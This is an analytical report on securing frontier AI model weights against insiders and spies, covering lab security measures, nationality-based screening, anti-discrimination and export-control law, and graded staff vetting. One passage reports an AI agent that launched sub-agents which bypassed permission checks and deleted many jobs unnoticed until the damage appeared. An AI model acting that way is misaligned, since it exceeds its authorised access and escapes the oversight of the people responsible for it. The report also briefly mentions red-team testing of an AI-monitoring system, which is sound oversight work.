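Anthropic acknowledges that its protections are designed to stop criminal groups, activist hackers and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that use previously unknown software flaws. It adds that no frontier developer currently meets the higher standard of stopping those attackers too. Both statements come from its 186-page August 2026 risk report, as summarized by the security blog ai.rud.is in *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

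The exclusion could be large. Anthropic's scaling policy, which sets out the safeguards it promises for more capable models, has defined a sophisticated insider as someone who has persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. On a plain reading, this includes the infrastructure engineers and researchers who work most closely with the weights, so the promised protection does not extend to threats from them, even if no foreign government is backing them.

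The August report lists ten security measures, including two-person approval for access to weights, limits on outgoing data, a list of approved programs, physical security keys, and hourly identity checks for cloud administrators. But Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without saying which, so outside readers can't tell whether the two-person rule covers every copy of the weights or how strict the data limits are.

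An incident in the report shows why the gaps matter. An employee whose AI use was not logged gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started further agents that skipped permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic learned of the agents only because of the damage. The company believes the deletion was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm this. Copying a file from the same cluster would have caused no such damage, so it might have gone unnoticed.

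In the other, contractors at data-labelling companies obtained a key that gave them access to Mythos Preview, then one of Anthropic's most capable models, for about two weeks. They used models outside their assigned work, and Anthropic found out from an outside tip, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes, and nobody reached the weights. The measures that protect the weights worked, but they did not stop people who were not even employees from querying a model that the public could not use.

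Anthropic told Axios that it routinely trains exploratory models it doesn't intend to release, including one its risk report calls "Model 2" (Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026)). No customer has ever used these models, so outsiders can't distil them, which may make their weights especially tempting to steal.

According to Delaney and colleagues, OpenAI's safety framework calls for safeguards that can withstand hostile insiders, outsiders and misaligned models. This is a requirement OpenAI sets itself, not a claim that it can already withstand an employee working for a state. The passage they cite from Google DeepMind's framework is about a different threat, a model that undermines human control. Neither passage contradicts Anthropic's statement that nobody meets the higher standard.

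Labs' practice may be weaker than the frameworks suggest. In *Security*, an undated talk on protecting data centres and weights, the director of the SL5 Task Force said that researchers at AI labs sometimes still keep weights on their own laptops. RAND rules this out from SL2 upward. The director named no lab, and labs may have stopped since.

### Intelligence hires, separate offices and false applicants

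By November 2026, several labs were using staff monitoring and restrictions on office access, as well as computer security, to guard against espionage. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that OpenAI had hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices with turnstiles and "tented spaces", while Anthropic had recruited from US intelligence for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff. At Meta, staff from other teams cannot enter the building that houses the Superintelligence Lab, and even senior vice-presidents need approval to visit.

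Separate offices protect conversations and whiteboards as well as files. They don't protect against the people who work inside them, and they make it harder for teams to learn from each other.

In a filing with the US financial regulator before its share sale, Anthropic wrote that it has been, and expects to remain, a target of "individuals seeking employment under false identities". It also warned that state-backed groups and competitors could put pressure on employees. Companies have a legal reason to list every risk they can think of in such a filing, but the statement about applicants is stronger evidence than the warning about pressure on staff because it describes something that has already happened.

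A lab that screened by nationality could easily miss such an applicant. Someone with a convincing false American identity would appear to need no export licence and would attract less scrutiny than an honest colleague on a work visa. Verifying applicants' identities would catch more of these applicants than checking their nationality.

On 8 December 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) said it was working with AI labs to defend against foreign intelligence services that "are actively targeting their models, research, and people". The agency was responding to reports that it was slowing technological progress (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). In the statement, the NSA did not name the labs or say whether it was helping them vet staff.

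### What outsiders can check

Most of what the public knows about weight security comes from the labs themselves or from people who spoke to reporters anonymously.

| Subject | Evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's ten measures | The company's own risk report | The caveats on six of them |
| Offices closed to other staff at OpenAI and Meta | Unnamed people who spoke to the Financial Times | How often people get in anyway |
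| Applicants with false identities at Anthropic | A statement to the financial regulator | How many applied, and whether any got a job |
| The NSA's work with labs | The agency's own statement | Which labs it helps, and how |
| SL5 protection | A draft standard with a target of 2028 or 2029 | A lab that has built it |

There appears to be no public, independent audit of weight security at Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The nearest equivalents come from METR, a non-profit group that evaluates AI models, and neither tested whether a person could take the weights. METR (2026) used unpublished evidence to review Anthropic's report on whether its model Claude Opus 4.6 might commit sabotage. A METR employee also spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's system for monitoring the AI models used inside the company and found several new weaknesses, only some of which Anthropic has since fixed.

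An accepted method for such an audit may not exist yet. In *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), more than 20 experts and industry leaders ranked developing auditing methods for AI companies among the field's ten most important tasks. The same list includes confidential computing and a tamper-proof hardware module for weights. Several of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells security audits to AI labs and would profit from more demand for them. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers check the paper for bias.

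California and New York require frontier developers to describe how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, but Delaney and colleagues note that neither state sets a minimum standard for the plan. Companies that have signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must also protect against insider threats. The confidential annex that Delaney and colleagues propose would state how many people hold each level of access, how the company vets them and how many security violations it has recorded. A regulator could then find out how many people can copy the weights.

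## Nationality as a screening test: the China Initiative and the discrimination cases

Most of RAND's measures restrict everyone with access to the weights. Screening by nationality is cheaper, because a lab already collects much of the information for visa petitions and export licences. Administration officials in Washington suggested barring foreign employees from frontier models before dropping the idea in June 2026. Such screening would work only as well as nationality predicts theft, and a lab would also need to know whether the law allows it.

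### The China Initiative

In 2018 the US Justice Department launched the China Initiative, a programme to detect and prosecute Chinese espionage, especially against companies. One of its aims was to develop a strategy for "non-traditional collectors", meaning researchers in laboratories, universities and the defence industry whom China might persuade to pass on technology.

The Justice Department cited its own cases to justify its focus on China. About 80 percent of its economic espionage prosecutions alleged conduct that would benefit the Chinese state, and around 60 percent of its trade-secret cases had some link to China, according to a department page reproduced in the USC US-China Institute's *Information About the Department of Justice's China Initiative* (2021). Those percentages reflect where prosecutors believed the secrets were going, not the defendants' nationality.

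The FBI's investigations far outnumbered the prosecutions. In January 2022 its director, Christopher Wray, said that the bureau had more than 2,000 investigations into Chinese attempts to steal information and technology, and that it opened a new one about every 12 hours, a rate of over 700 a year (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2025). In *Espionage, Espionage-Related Crimes, and Immigration*, Nowrasteh (2021) counted 30 people whom the Justice Department had prosecuted under the initiative by the end of 2019, excluding hackers and others who never entered the United States.

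Eighteen of the 30 defendants faced charges that fit the ordinary idea of spying: twelve for economic espionage or conspiracy to steal trade secrets, four for acting as an agent of a foreign government, and two for offences involving defence information. Six others were charged with smuggling, and most of the rest with offences such as visa fraud, filing a false tax return or not disclosing conflicts of interest.

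The academic cases were much weaker. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2021) reported Justice Department figures showing 12 prosecutions of people at academic institutions in nearly three years, with four convictions. The government offered no evidence of economic espionage in any of the four. Law360's *'Overheated'* later counted nearly two dozen indicted academics. Most were accused of errors on government forms or false statements to investigators, and more of the cases ended in dismissal than in conviction.

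The initiative did catch real spies. Inkstick's *An Elegy for the Justice Department's China Initiative* mentions a senior Chinese intelligence officer and a former CIA officer. But four of the 30 defendants were born in the United States. They included Kevin Mallory, who had worked for the CIA, and Ron Hansen, who had worked for the Defense Intelligence Agency, and a test based on nationality would have cleared both men.

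Olsen, the head of the department's National Security Division, ended the initiative in February 2022. In *Countering Nation-State Threats*, Olsen (2022) said that grouping cases under the initiative's name had contributed to a "harmful perception" that the department applied a lower standard to conduct linked to China. Scientists had also complained that the grant-fraud cases were creating a climate of fear. Olsen did not concede that prosecutors had been biased, and he still singled out China's government as a threat. He promised closer supervision of academic cases and a strategy that covered several hostile states.

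### Spies by birthplace

The broadest count of spies by origin also comes from Nowrasteh, who directs immigration studies at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that favours immigration. He used court records, government announcements and news reports to identify 1,485 people who spied in the United States between 1990 and 2019. He divided the number from each country by the number of people from that country who lived in or visited the United States.

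| Place of birth | Identified spies | Annual chance of being one | Spies without arms-export cases | Annual chance without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 583 | 1 in 13.1 million | 296 | 1 in 25.8 million |
| All other countries | 890 | 1 in 2.2 million | 374 | 1 in 5.3 million |
| China | 184 | 1 in 404,000 | 121 | 1 in 614,000 |

People born abroad were about six times as likely as native-born Americans to be identified as spies. People born in China were about 32 times as likely, or 42 times excluding the arms-export cases. But the chance was tiny for every group.

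More than half of the 1,485 people counted as spies broke the law on arms exports, many by supplying weapons to Mexican drug cartels, so the columns that exclude arms-export offenders are more relevant to an AI lab. The count also includes some people who had been charged but not yet tried. On the other hand, the population figures count a tourist who stayed a week the same as someone who lived in the country all year, which probably makes the rate for foreign-born residents look lower than it was.

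Birthplace is also a poor match for the categories in export law. Someone who arrived from Shanghai at age two and became an American citizen counts as China-born in these figures but is not a foreign person.

Of the 276 people who spied for China, 171 were born there, 65 in the United States, 20 in Taiwan and 20 elsewhere. An employer that watched only people born in China would have missed the other 105, or 38 percent.

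Spying on companies is the kind of espionage most like theft from a lab. Excluding arms-export cases, Nowrasteh found 396 people who had spied on companies, of whom 157 were born in the United States and 85 in China. Of the 396, 122 acted for their own gain or for an American business, and 109 acted for China.

A Defense Department study of Americans who spied against their own country had similarly mixed results. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Changing Face* reports that spies since 1990 were more likely than earlier ones to be naturalised citizens with foreign ties, but 65 percent were still native-born. Two-thirds of the spies since 1990 had volunteered, so foreign services had not needed to find them.

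### What arrest records leave out

All these figures count only people who were caught, and the government chose where to look. Nowrasteh found 17 China-born spies from 1990 to 2003 and 167 from 2004 to 2019. China may have spied much more in the later period, the FBI may have paid more attention to Chinese spying, or both.

He also warns that prosecutors may ignore spies from friendly countries. They rarely brought cases over Israeli spying in the mid-1990s, although the government believed there was a significant amount of it. The database is also more likely to include a scientist who clumsily copies files than a trained intelligence officer, whatever country either works for.

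Some of the people charged were innocent, and the proportion may have differed by race. *Prosecuting Chinese “Spies”*, a study by the lawyer Andrew Chongseh Kim, examined 136 cases under the Economic Espionage Act from 1997 to 2015, with 187 defendants. Kim found that Chinese and other Asian defendants were twice as likely to be innocent as defendants of other races. One explanation is that prosecutors charged Asian defendants on weaker evidence, though Kim also allows for benign causes.

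A later study by Kim and the Committee of 100 (2021), an association of prominent Chinese Americans, estimated that one in three Asian Americans accused of espionage may have been falsely accused. It also found that the Justice Department was much more likely to publicise cases against people with Asian names. The two studies share an author, so the second does not independently confirm the first. Names are also a better guide to ancestry than to nationality.

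False accusations alone cannot explain the gap in the birthplace figures. If a third of the China-born people in the database were innocent and everyone else was guilty, the ratio excluding arms-export cases would fall from 42 to 28. Unequal detection could explain much more of the gap. If the FBI were ten times as likely to catch a China-born offender as an American one, the true ratio would be only about four. Nobody knows how much detection differs, so the data are much stronger evidence that the risk is uneven than of any particular ratio.

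### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose the risk does differ by nationality. A lab has 10,000 employees, 2,000 of them from country X. One in 200 employees from country X would steal its secrets, compared with one in 1,000 of the others, a fivefold difference. Both rates are deliberately far higher than any in the spy data.

| | From country X | Everyone else | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
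| Employees | 2,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
| Would steal | 10 | 8 | 18 |
| Honest | 1,990 | 7,992 | 9,982 |

If the lab flags everyone from country X, it flags ten thieves and 1,990 honest people, so 99.5 percent of those flagged have stolen nothing. It also misses eight of the 18 thieves, or 44 percent.

If nationality were much more strongly linked to theft, the lab would miss fewer thieves, but most of the people it flagged would still be honest. Suppose the rate for country X were 30 times the rate for everyone else. The group would then contain 60 of the 68 thieves, so the lab would miss only eight, but 1,940 of the 2,000 people it flagged would be honest.

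Doctors often use crude screening tests, which can be worthwhile if a positive result leads to an inexpensive, accurate follow-up and does little harm in the meantime. A defender of nationality screening could fairly make this comparison, and it would justify an extra check of access logs more easily than refusing someone a job. But no accurate follow-up test exists for an employee who has not yet stolen anything.

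Unlike a disease, a foreign intelligence service can adapt to a screening test. If it knows that a lab distrusts people from country X, it can recruit someone from elsewhere. The lab would do better to base its monitoring on access. RAND would allow at most 50 people direct access to the weights. Monitoring them would involve far fewer honest people than monitoring 2,000, and it would also cover the Americans among them.

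### The American who spied for Saudi Arabia

Ahmad Abouammo's case shows that an offender can fall outside the suspected group. Twitter hired him, a US citizen, as a media partnerships manager in 2013, according to Ballotpedia's *Abouammo v. United States*. Washington Examiner's *High court sides with ex-Twitter employee who gave Saudi Arabia secrets* (2026) reports that while working in San Francisco, he gave a Saudi official confidential information about dissidents who used the platform in exchange for $300,000.

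A jury convicted the former Twitter employee in 2022, and the judge sentenced him to more than three years in prison. An appeals court upheld the conviction but ordered the judge to reconsider the sentence (Bloomberg Government's *Supreme Court to Hear Ex-Twitter Employee’s Saudi Spying Case* (2025)). In June 2026 the Supreme Court unanimously overturned his conviction on one charge, falsifying a document to obstruct the FBI, because prosecutors had tried him for it in the wrong state (Raymond's *US Supreme Court overturns ex-Twitter employee’s obstruction conviction in Saudi spy case* (2026)). The ruling did not depend on whether he had passed information to the Saudis.

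A nationality test would have missed Abouammo, but it would have flagged the other Twitter employee the FBI accused, an engineer who was a Saudi citizen. Both had access to information the Saudi government wanted about its critics.

### The case for taking nationality into account

China's National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires Chinese organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. An honest Chinese engineer in California could face a legal demand from Beijing that a Canadian colleague would not. The law is evidence of what Chinese officials may demand, but not of how often they demand it of engineers abroad or how many of those engineers comply.

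Officials can also threaten relatives. US prosecutors charged nine people over Operation Fox Hunt, an alleged campaign to force certain Chinese nationals to return to China. They allege that the participants threatened one target's daughter over social media and brought his elderly father from China to tell his son that the family would suffer if he did not return. Olsen described the case in the speech in which he ended the China Initiative. Someone who wanted a lab's files could use the same threats.

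Money and career prospects are a gentler form of influence. China has more than 200 programmes for recruiting talent. The best known, the Thousand Talents Plan, set out to recruit 2,000 people and had attracted more than 7,000 by 2017, according to a report cited by Nowrasteh. He notes such rewards could tempt researchers to bring stolen work with them, but finds only fragmentary evidence that this happens. Linwei Ding, the engineer convicted of stealing from Google, had applied to a Chinese government talent programme.

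These are good reasons for a security team to know which governments might approach its staff, but weaker reasons to exclude a nationality, because nationality is only a rough guide to the circumstances that expose someone to pressure. An American citizen with parents in Shanghai may be easier to threaten than a Chinese citizen whose whole family lives in California. Recruitment programmes also make offers to people with no Chinese background. Screening employees' contacts and conduct is a more direct way to identify these circumstances.

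Exclusion can make coercion easier. An engineer whose father has received a threat needs to trust the lab enough to report it. If the lab already treats the engineer as a suspect, the engineer may feel safer saying nothing. Olsen similarly argued that a loss of trust in the Justice Department could alienate the communities that the Chinese government targets as victims.

### The legal limits on hiring

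Two federal laws limit what a lab can do with this information. According to the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans discrimination by race, ethnicity and national origin in hiring, pay, promotion and other conditions of work. The firm says the Immigration and Nationality Act restricts discrimination in hiring and firing, including on grounds of citizenship, by employers with four or more workers.

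The ban on citizenship discrimination protects US citizens and nationals, refugees, people with asylum and recent permanent residents, according to the Labor Department's page *Citizenship and immigration status*. It does not protect workers on H-1B visas, so a lab has more freedom to reject them on the grounds that their work would need an export licence. Title VII still applies to them, however. Keeping a naturalised American away from sensitive work because she was born in China could also violate Title VII, which covers conditions of work as well as hiring.

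Export rules do not excuse discrimination in hiring. The Justice Department's *How to Avoid Immigration-Related Discrimination when Complying with U.S. Export Control Laws* (2024) explains that the EAR and the ITAR contain no hiring requirements. An employer may limit a job to citizens if a law, regulation, executive order or government contract requires it. A lab with a classified contract might therefore have to reserve some jobs for citizens, but the contract would not justify reserving the rest.

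A lab can still ask about citizenship to find out whether someone needs a licence. The department advises asking only people whose jobs involve controlled items, telling them why, and keeping this check separate from the check of every new employee's permission to work.

The General Motors case shows how a company can discriminate while trying to comply with export law. According to the Justice Department, until at least September 2021 the company required permanent residents to show an unexpired foreign passport before it would employ them. The passport was unnecessary because a green card already showed that the company needed no export license to share controlled technology with them. General Motors also combined its export check with its check on permission to work, and so demanded particular documents from new employees who were not citizens. In a 2023 settlement, it agreed to pay $365,000,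 change its procedures and accept monitoring.

In a more serious case, the Justice Department accused SpaceX in August 2023 of discouraging refugees and people granted asylum from applying, and of refusing to hire them, between 2018 and 2022. The department said SpaceX had wrongly claimed that export law allowed it to hire only citizens and green-card holders. The jobs included cooks, baristas and dishwashers as well as rocket engineers.

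No judge decided whether SpaceX had discriminated. The company sued to stop the proceedings, and a federal court in Texas halted them in November 2023 (JURIST's *US federal court blocks DOJ proceedings against SpaceX* (2023)). SpaceX had argued that the system of administrative judges hearing the case was probably unconstitutional (Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Suit Over Alleged SpaceX Immigrant Hiring Bias Dropped* (2025)). In February 2025, under the Trump administration, the Justice Department moved to drop the case and bar itself from bringing it again (FOX 4's *Dept. of Justice wants to drop lawsuit against Elon Musk's SpaceX* (2025)). The dismissal did not change the law on hiring refugees.

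### Enforcement since 2025

The Trump administration has since focused more on employers that favour foreign workers over Americans. In November 2025 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, released training materials on "Anti-American bias" (Economic Policy Institute, *EEOC updates agency materials on national origin discrimination* (2025)). The commission also removed a section on citizenship discrimination from its guidance page (Epstein Becker Green, *The EEOC, DOJ, and DOL Amplify National Origin Discrimination as an Enforcement Priority*). In April 2026 the Justice Department settled with a staffing firm that had allegedly favoured H-1B holders in its job advertisements (Ogletree Deakins, *Justice Department Targets Visa Preference in Job Ads* (2026)).

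The department still pursues the older kind of case. Its published summaries, *IER Letters of Resolutions FY 2026*, include one involving a Miami manufacturer and distributor that had described too narrowly who counts as a US person under export law. In March 2026 the company agreed to correct this and train its staff. In another case, a naturalised citizen said a staffing company withdrew a job offer after she showed her naturalisation certificate. She received $5,600 in back pay.

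These sums are small, and no AI lab appears in the summaries. But a lab that sponsors many H-1B workers could face complaints both from American applicants who accuse it of preferring visa holders and from refugees who accuse it of using export law as a reason to reject them. Workers can file these complaints themselves, so a lab cannot rely on the administration's priorities to protect it.

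## Control plans and graded vetting for foreign employees

Export law treats employees differently according to citizenship and residence, so a lab has to check nationality even though it is a poor guide to who will steal. In a July 2026 article for Just Security, Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel of the Law Reform Institute proposed a way to do this without excluding foreign staff. They want every frontier lab whose foreign employees might reach controlled information to write a technology control plan setting out who may see it and under what conditions. The lab would then vet employees according to the damage their access could do.

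### What a control plan contains

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) looks for six elements in a control plan. It published the list before 2013, so the examples in the right-hand column only illustrate how an AI lab might apply them.

| Element | Possible application in an AI lab |
|---|---|
| Management commitment | An executive who can refuse access even when a launch is close |
| Physical security | Separate rooms for weapons-related tests |
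| Information security | Permissions on code and weights, and records of what staff ask internal models |
| Personnel screening | Checks that get stricter as access grows |
| Training | Teaching evaluators that a shared screen can be an export |
| Self-evaluation | Regular audits of who has access and whether they still need it |

Information security is the part of a control plan that AI changes most. A chipmaker can log who opened which file, but file logs miss controlled information that a model generates and that was never in a file. Khawam and Schnabel therefore recommend logging employees' prompts to internal models and the models' responses. They argue that this deters misuse, helps the lab detect violations and gives it the records it needs to report them voluntarily.

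By the time a compliance officer finds the release of a controlled answer in a log, the evaluator has already read it. If the officer is a foreign person too, reading the log may be a second export. Logs also help only if someone reads them. OpenAI had a log of the questions that prosecutors attribute to Abdulrahman Alfozan, but there is no public sign that anyone read it in time. For planned weapons tests, it is safer to decide beforehand who may take part.

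### Three grades of vetting

Khawam and Schnabel would have the lab limit its vetting of most employees to confirming their citizenship and immigration status and looking them up on the government's lists of restricted parties.

The lab would also review the foreign contacts of people who query unreleased models or run weapons-related or hacking tests. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would face the closest scrutiny. They would fill in a detailed questionnaire, and the lab would keep checking them for as long as they had that access. The government grades its own jobs in much the same way, by how much damage the person in them could do, and the draft SL5 standard proposes something similar for AI labs.

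The middle grade could become very large. Labs often let staff use a new model for weeks or months before its release, and everyone with that access would need the contacts review. A lab would have to either restrict early access or vet a large part of its workforce.

The grades also leave out people who can read valuable code and documents but have no special access to models. Linwei Ding copied documents about Google's data centres that his job let him open, so he might have needed only the lowest grade. Moving everyone with broad access to source code into the middle grade would close this gap, but at many labs that could include most of the engineers.

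### The contacts test

Khawam and Schnabel take the contacts review from section 126.18 of the State Department's arms rules, the ITAR. The section covers foreign companies that lawfully receive American defence articles or technical data, such as a British manufacturer with an employee from a third country. The Department of State's *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2011), a rule on employees of other nationalities, added the section after earlier requirements had raised privacy concerns and caused friction with American allies. An American lab can use the same questions, but the section doesn't authorise it to share anything.

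Under eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*, the foreign company can rely on a security clearance from its own government. Otherwise it must put the employee under a non-disclosure agreement and screen them for "substantive contacts" with restricted countries. Such contacts include regular travel to those countries, a home or salary there, business relationships, and recent or continuing contact with their nationals. The company must keep the screening records for five years.

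Nationality alone does not bar anyone under this test, but the State Department presumes a risk of diversion if an employee has substantive contacts with people from certain countries. The January 2025 text reproduced by FindLaw lists Belarus, Burma, China, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Syria and Venezuela.

Read literally, the test would cover a Chinese engineer who phones her parents in Chengdu every week, because she has continuing contact with Chinese nationals. It would also cover an American with a Chinese husband. A lab that copied the wording and the presumption would be applying something close to a nationality test to its Chinese staff. The lab would do better to treat family calls as normal and look more closely at payments, job offers and requests for information about work.

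The list of countries is also too narrow for an AI lab. Saudi Arabia is not among the countries with a policy of denial, so the messages Alfozan allegedly exchanged with a Saudi royal would not have counted. A lab could instead ask about dealings with any foreign government or foreign state-controlled company.

### The clearance guidelines

For the most sensitive roles, Khawam and Schnabel would adapt SEAD-4, the guidelines that US officials use to decide who may hold a security clearance. The Department of Energy (2017) also uses them to decide who may have access to its secrets. They cover 13 subjects, including foreign influence, finances, personal conduct and sexual behaviour. RAND explains that officials make an "overall common sense judgment" in which no single issue automatically disqualifies a person, but they resolve any doubt in favour of national security.

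Khawam and Schnabel pick out foreign influence, foreign preference and financial vulnerability, but even these need changes before a lab can use them for foreign staff. A French engineer who travels on a French passport and votes in French elections, for example, is not showing a suspicious foreign preference. The first guideline, on allegiance to the United States, makes even less sense for her.

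The rule about doubts would also be harsh in a lab, because there will always be some doubt about an engineer whose parents live under an authoritarian government, however honest the engineer is. But a lab can limit access instead of simply granting or refusing it. It could let the engineer work on the storage system but require a colleague to approve every copy of the weights.

### Licences for people from different countries

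Even if an employee does well in vetting, the lab must still get any licence that export law requires. Some licence exceptions allow companies to share certain controlled technology with citizens of partner countries. No comparable exception covers Chinese citizens, according to Just Security, so their employers must apply to BIS for a licence.

Each export license application can cover only one person, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) returns any that name more. According to the BIS *Guidelines for Preparing Export License Applications Involving Foreign Persons* (2024), the employer submits the person's passport, visa and work permit, the employer's technology control plan, and a letter explaining what the person will do with the technology and where. The person's résumé must list every citizenship, college degree, job and period of military service, and explain any gaps. Officials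 use the résumé to judge whether the technology might be diverted.

BIS's policy is to approve an application if it sees no unacceptable risk of diversion and the employer accepts the conditions. The employee must certify in writing that they understand the terms. The employer reports every year on the person's job and immigration status, and the licence lasts only as long as the visa and work permit are valid. A lab with 30 such employees would have to file 30 applications and, in most cases, 30 reports a year.

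The licence application form suits a chip designer better than a model evaluator. The employer must identify the technology by its number on the control list and describe the limits of what it will share. A lab can do this for a manufacturer's documents, but it cannot know in advance what a model will write. It could apply for a licence for the subject a test is meant to cover, but that licence might not cover the model's output on another controlled subject.

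The lab must also keep the employee away from the controlled work while BIS considers the application. That wait is tolerable for someone who will do the job for years, but a license is much less useful for a test that has to finish within three weeks, about as long as outside testers had with GPT-5.

Khawam and Schnabel conclude that the ITAR's policy of denial for Chinese nationals may require labs to exclude them from work designed to draw weapons-related answers from a model, but not from general access to models. This is a far smaller restriction than the June 2026 order to Anthropic. To comply with discrimination law, a lab would have to base the restriction on the licence rule and not on ancestry, so an American citizen born in Shanghai could still take part.

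### California's law on background reports

The law in California, the labs' home state, makes deep vetting harder. Under the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that uses an outside firm's investigative report on an employee or applicant must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get written permission and let the person request a copy of the report.

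Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, a nonpartisan organisation that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can stop companies from checking for foreign influence. He testified that a counterintelligence assessment "is not something that should be shared with the employment candidate". A candidate who is a spy could learn from the assessment which contacts the investigators had found and which they had missed.

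The right to a copy of the report protects honest people too. An investigator may confuse two people with the same name, or mistake a cousin's employer for the applicant's. An applicant who never sees the report can't correct it and may not know why the job went to someone else. Such errors would most affect employees with many foreign contacts.

Khawam and Schnabel suggest that Congress could override the procedural requirements for a defined set of sensitive AI jobs and leave the other protections in place. Under a narrower override, the lab could withhold intelligence about a suspected recruiter but still tell the applicant about an unpaid debt or a conviction, which the applicant can check.

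### The presidential memorandum

The other route is for the government to do the vetting. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, issued on 5 June 2026, told the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the National Security Agency (NSA) to develop partnerships with "willing" AI companies within 120 days, by 3 October. The partnerships "may include" help with vetting staff, along with threat intelligence, joint security tests and better protection for data centres.

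Khawam and Schnabel think vetting by a government agency could ease the problem with California's law. The agency would check an employee against intelligence files that no private firm can search, keep the sensitive findings and send the lab only a recommendation.

A bare recommendation would be hard for an employee to challenge, however. The Department of Energy has published procedures for resolving doubts about a person's eligibility for access, but the memorandum contains none for lab employees and creates no rights enforceable in court. A lab would struggle to ignore an intelligence agency's warning, even a mistaken one. Before agencies start advising on individual employees, the government should give those employees a way to answer the concerns it can disclose.

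It is not clear whether this help has begun. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA is teaming up with AI companies to tackle foreign spying threats* that the NSA is working with AI companies against foreign spying, but no agency has publicly said that it has vetted a lab's employee. The lack of a public statement is only weak evidence that none has, because the government keeps many of its dealings with the labs confidential, according to Tucker (2026) in *The government's AI guardrails are taking shape behind closed doors*.

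### Five invented employees

Five employees of an imaginary lab in San Francisco show how the proposal would work.

| Employee | Citizenship and status | Work | Vetting | Export licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mei | Chinese, H-1B visa | Builds the billing page | Status and lists | Not for this work |
| Jun | Chinese, H-1B visa | Tests an unreleased model's hacking ability | Foreign contacts | Probably, if the test involves technology for intrusion software |
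| Reza | Canadian, formerly Iranian, work visa | Tests the model's knowledge of viruses | Foreign contacts | Often not under the EAR; policy of denial under the ITAR |
| Lin | Chinese, green card | Runs the storage that holds the weights | Closest scrutiny | No |
| Laura | American | Can switch off the model's safeguards | Closest scrutiny | No |

Mei has the same passport and visa as Jun but needs no more vetting than an American on her team. If she moves to Jun's team, the lab should review her contacts before it changes her permissions. Gekker and colleagues also recommend new checks whenever someone's access changes significantly.

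A review of Jun's contacts shows weekly calls to his parents and no paid work abroad, so the lab lets him use the unreleased model. The lab applies for a BIS licence before he joins a test in which the model is prompted to develop attack tools. Until BIS decides, he can work on tasks unlikely to produce export-controlled answers, and the lab logs his prompts.

Under the EAR, Reza counts as Canadian, and Canada belongs to the Australia Group, so he can see many biological answers without a licence. But the ITAR also takes into account his former citizenship of Iran, which is on the State Department's list of countries denied licences. The lab therefore keeps him out of tests that might produce weapons data, even though he may have left Iran as a child.

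Lin could do more damage than Mei, Jun or Reza, but export law treats her like an American as long as the weights stay in the United States. Her parents live in Shanghai, and her brother works for a state-owned bank. Neither fact suggests that she is dishonest. The lab keeps her in the job, requires a second person's approval for any copy of the weights, and tells her who to call if anyone threatens her family.

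Laura borrowed $400,000 from a business partner in Dubai to save a failing restaurant, and she has missed two payments. According to the law firm Tully Legal, foreign financial interests are a concern under SEAD-4 "if they result in divided allegiance". The advice site HonestMOS notes that the guidelines set no dollar limit for debt, because the concern is whether someone could use it as leverage. The lab might stop Laura from disabling safeguards alone until she refinances the loan.

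The lab would learn about Laura's debt only if it vetted Americans too. Khawam and Schnabel write mainly about foreign employees because a control plan is a tool for complying with export law. A lab that limited its closest scrutiny to foreign persons in the legal sense would skip both Laura and Lin, the two people in the example who could do the most harm. The lab has to ask everyone in the same role the same questions to guard against theft.

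### Exclusion and clearances

Excluding all foreign persons from frontier models would be simpler, because the lab would need no deemed-export licences for that work and would make no judgements about anyone's family. Requiring government clearances would let officials investigate more deeply. The table compares how these two alternatives and graded vetting would treat the five employees, assuming that every role except Mei's would require a clearance.

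| Employee | Exclusion of foreign persons | Government clearances | Graded vetting of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mei | Loses access to frontier models | Keeps her job as it is | Keeps her job as it is |
| Jun | Loses access | Normally can't get one | Keeps access, but needs a licence for some tests |
| Reza | Loses access | Normally can't get one | Keeps access, but stays out of weapons tests |
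| Lin | No effect | Normally can't get one | Keeps access, with a second approver |
| Laura | No effect | May lose access over her debt | Keeps access, with limits until the debt is settled |

Under exclusion, the lab would lose three people, including one who builds a billing page, and the two with the most dangerous access would remain unchecked. Its advantage is legal certainty, because the lab could no longer make an unlicensed deemed export by accident. Khawam and Schnabel's plan provides much of that certainty by keeping a few people out of a few tests.

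Security clearances would address Laura's case better than exclusion does. Gekker and colleagues describe investigations that cover finances, foreign contacts, travel, drug use and mental health treatment, sometimes with a polygraph test. An applicant who lies can face legal consequences beyond losing the job. Cleared staff could also read classified warnings, otherwise unavailable to a lab, about how foreign intelligence services recruit.

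One objection to requiring security clearances has been that they take too long, but that objection may be weakening. The Pentagon's clearance agency says AI is cutting background checks from "months to hours" (DiMolfetta, 2026, *AI is taking background checks from 'months to hours,' clearance agency says*). Citizenship is the bigger obstacle, since even a permanent resident normally cannot get a clearance. A lab that required a clearance for every sensitive role would exclude more of its foreign staff from those roles than export law does.

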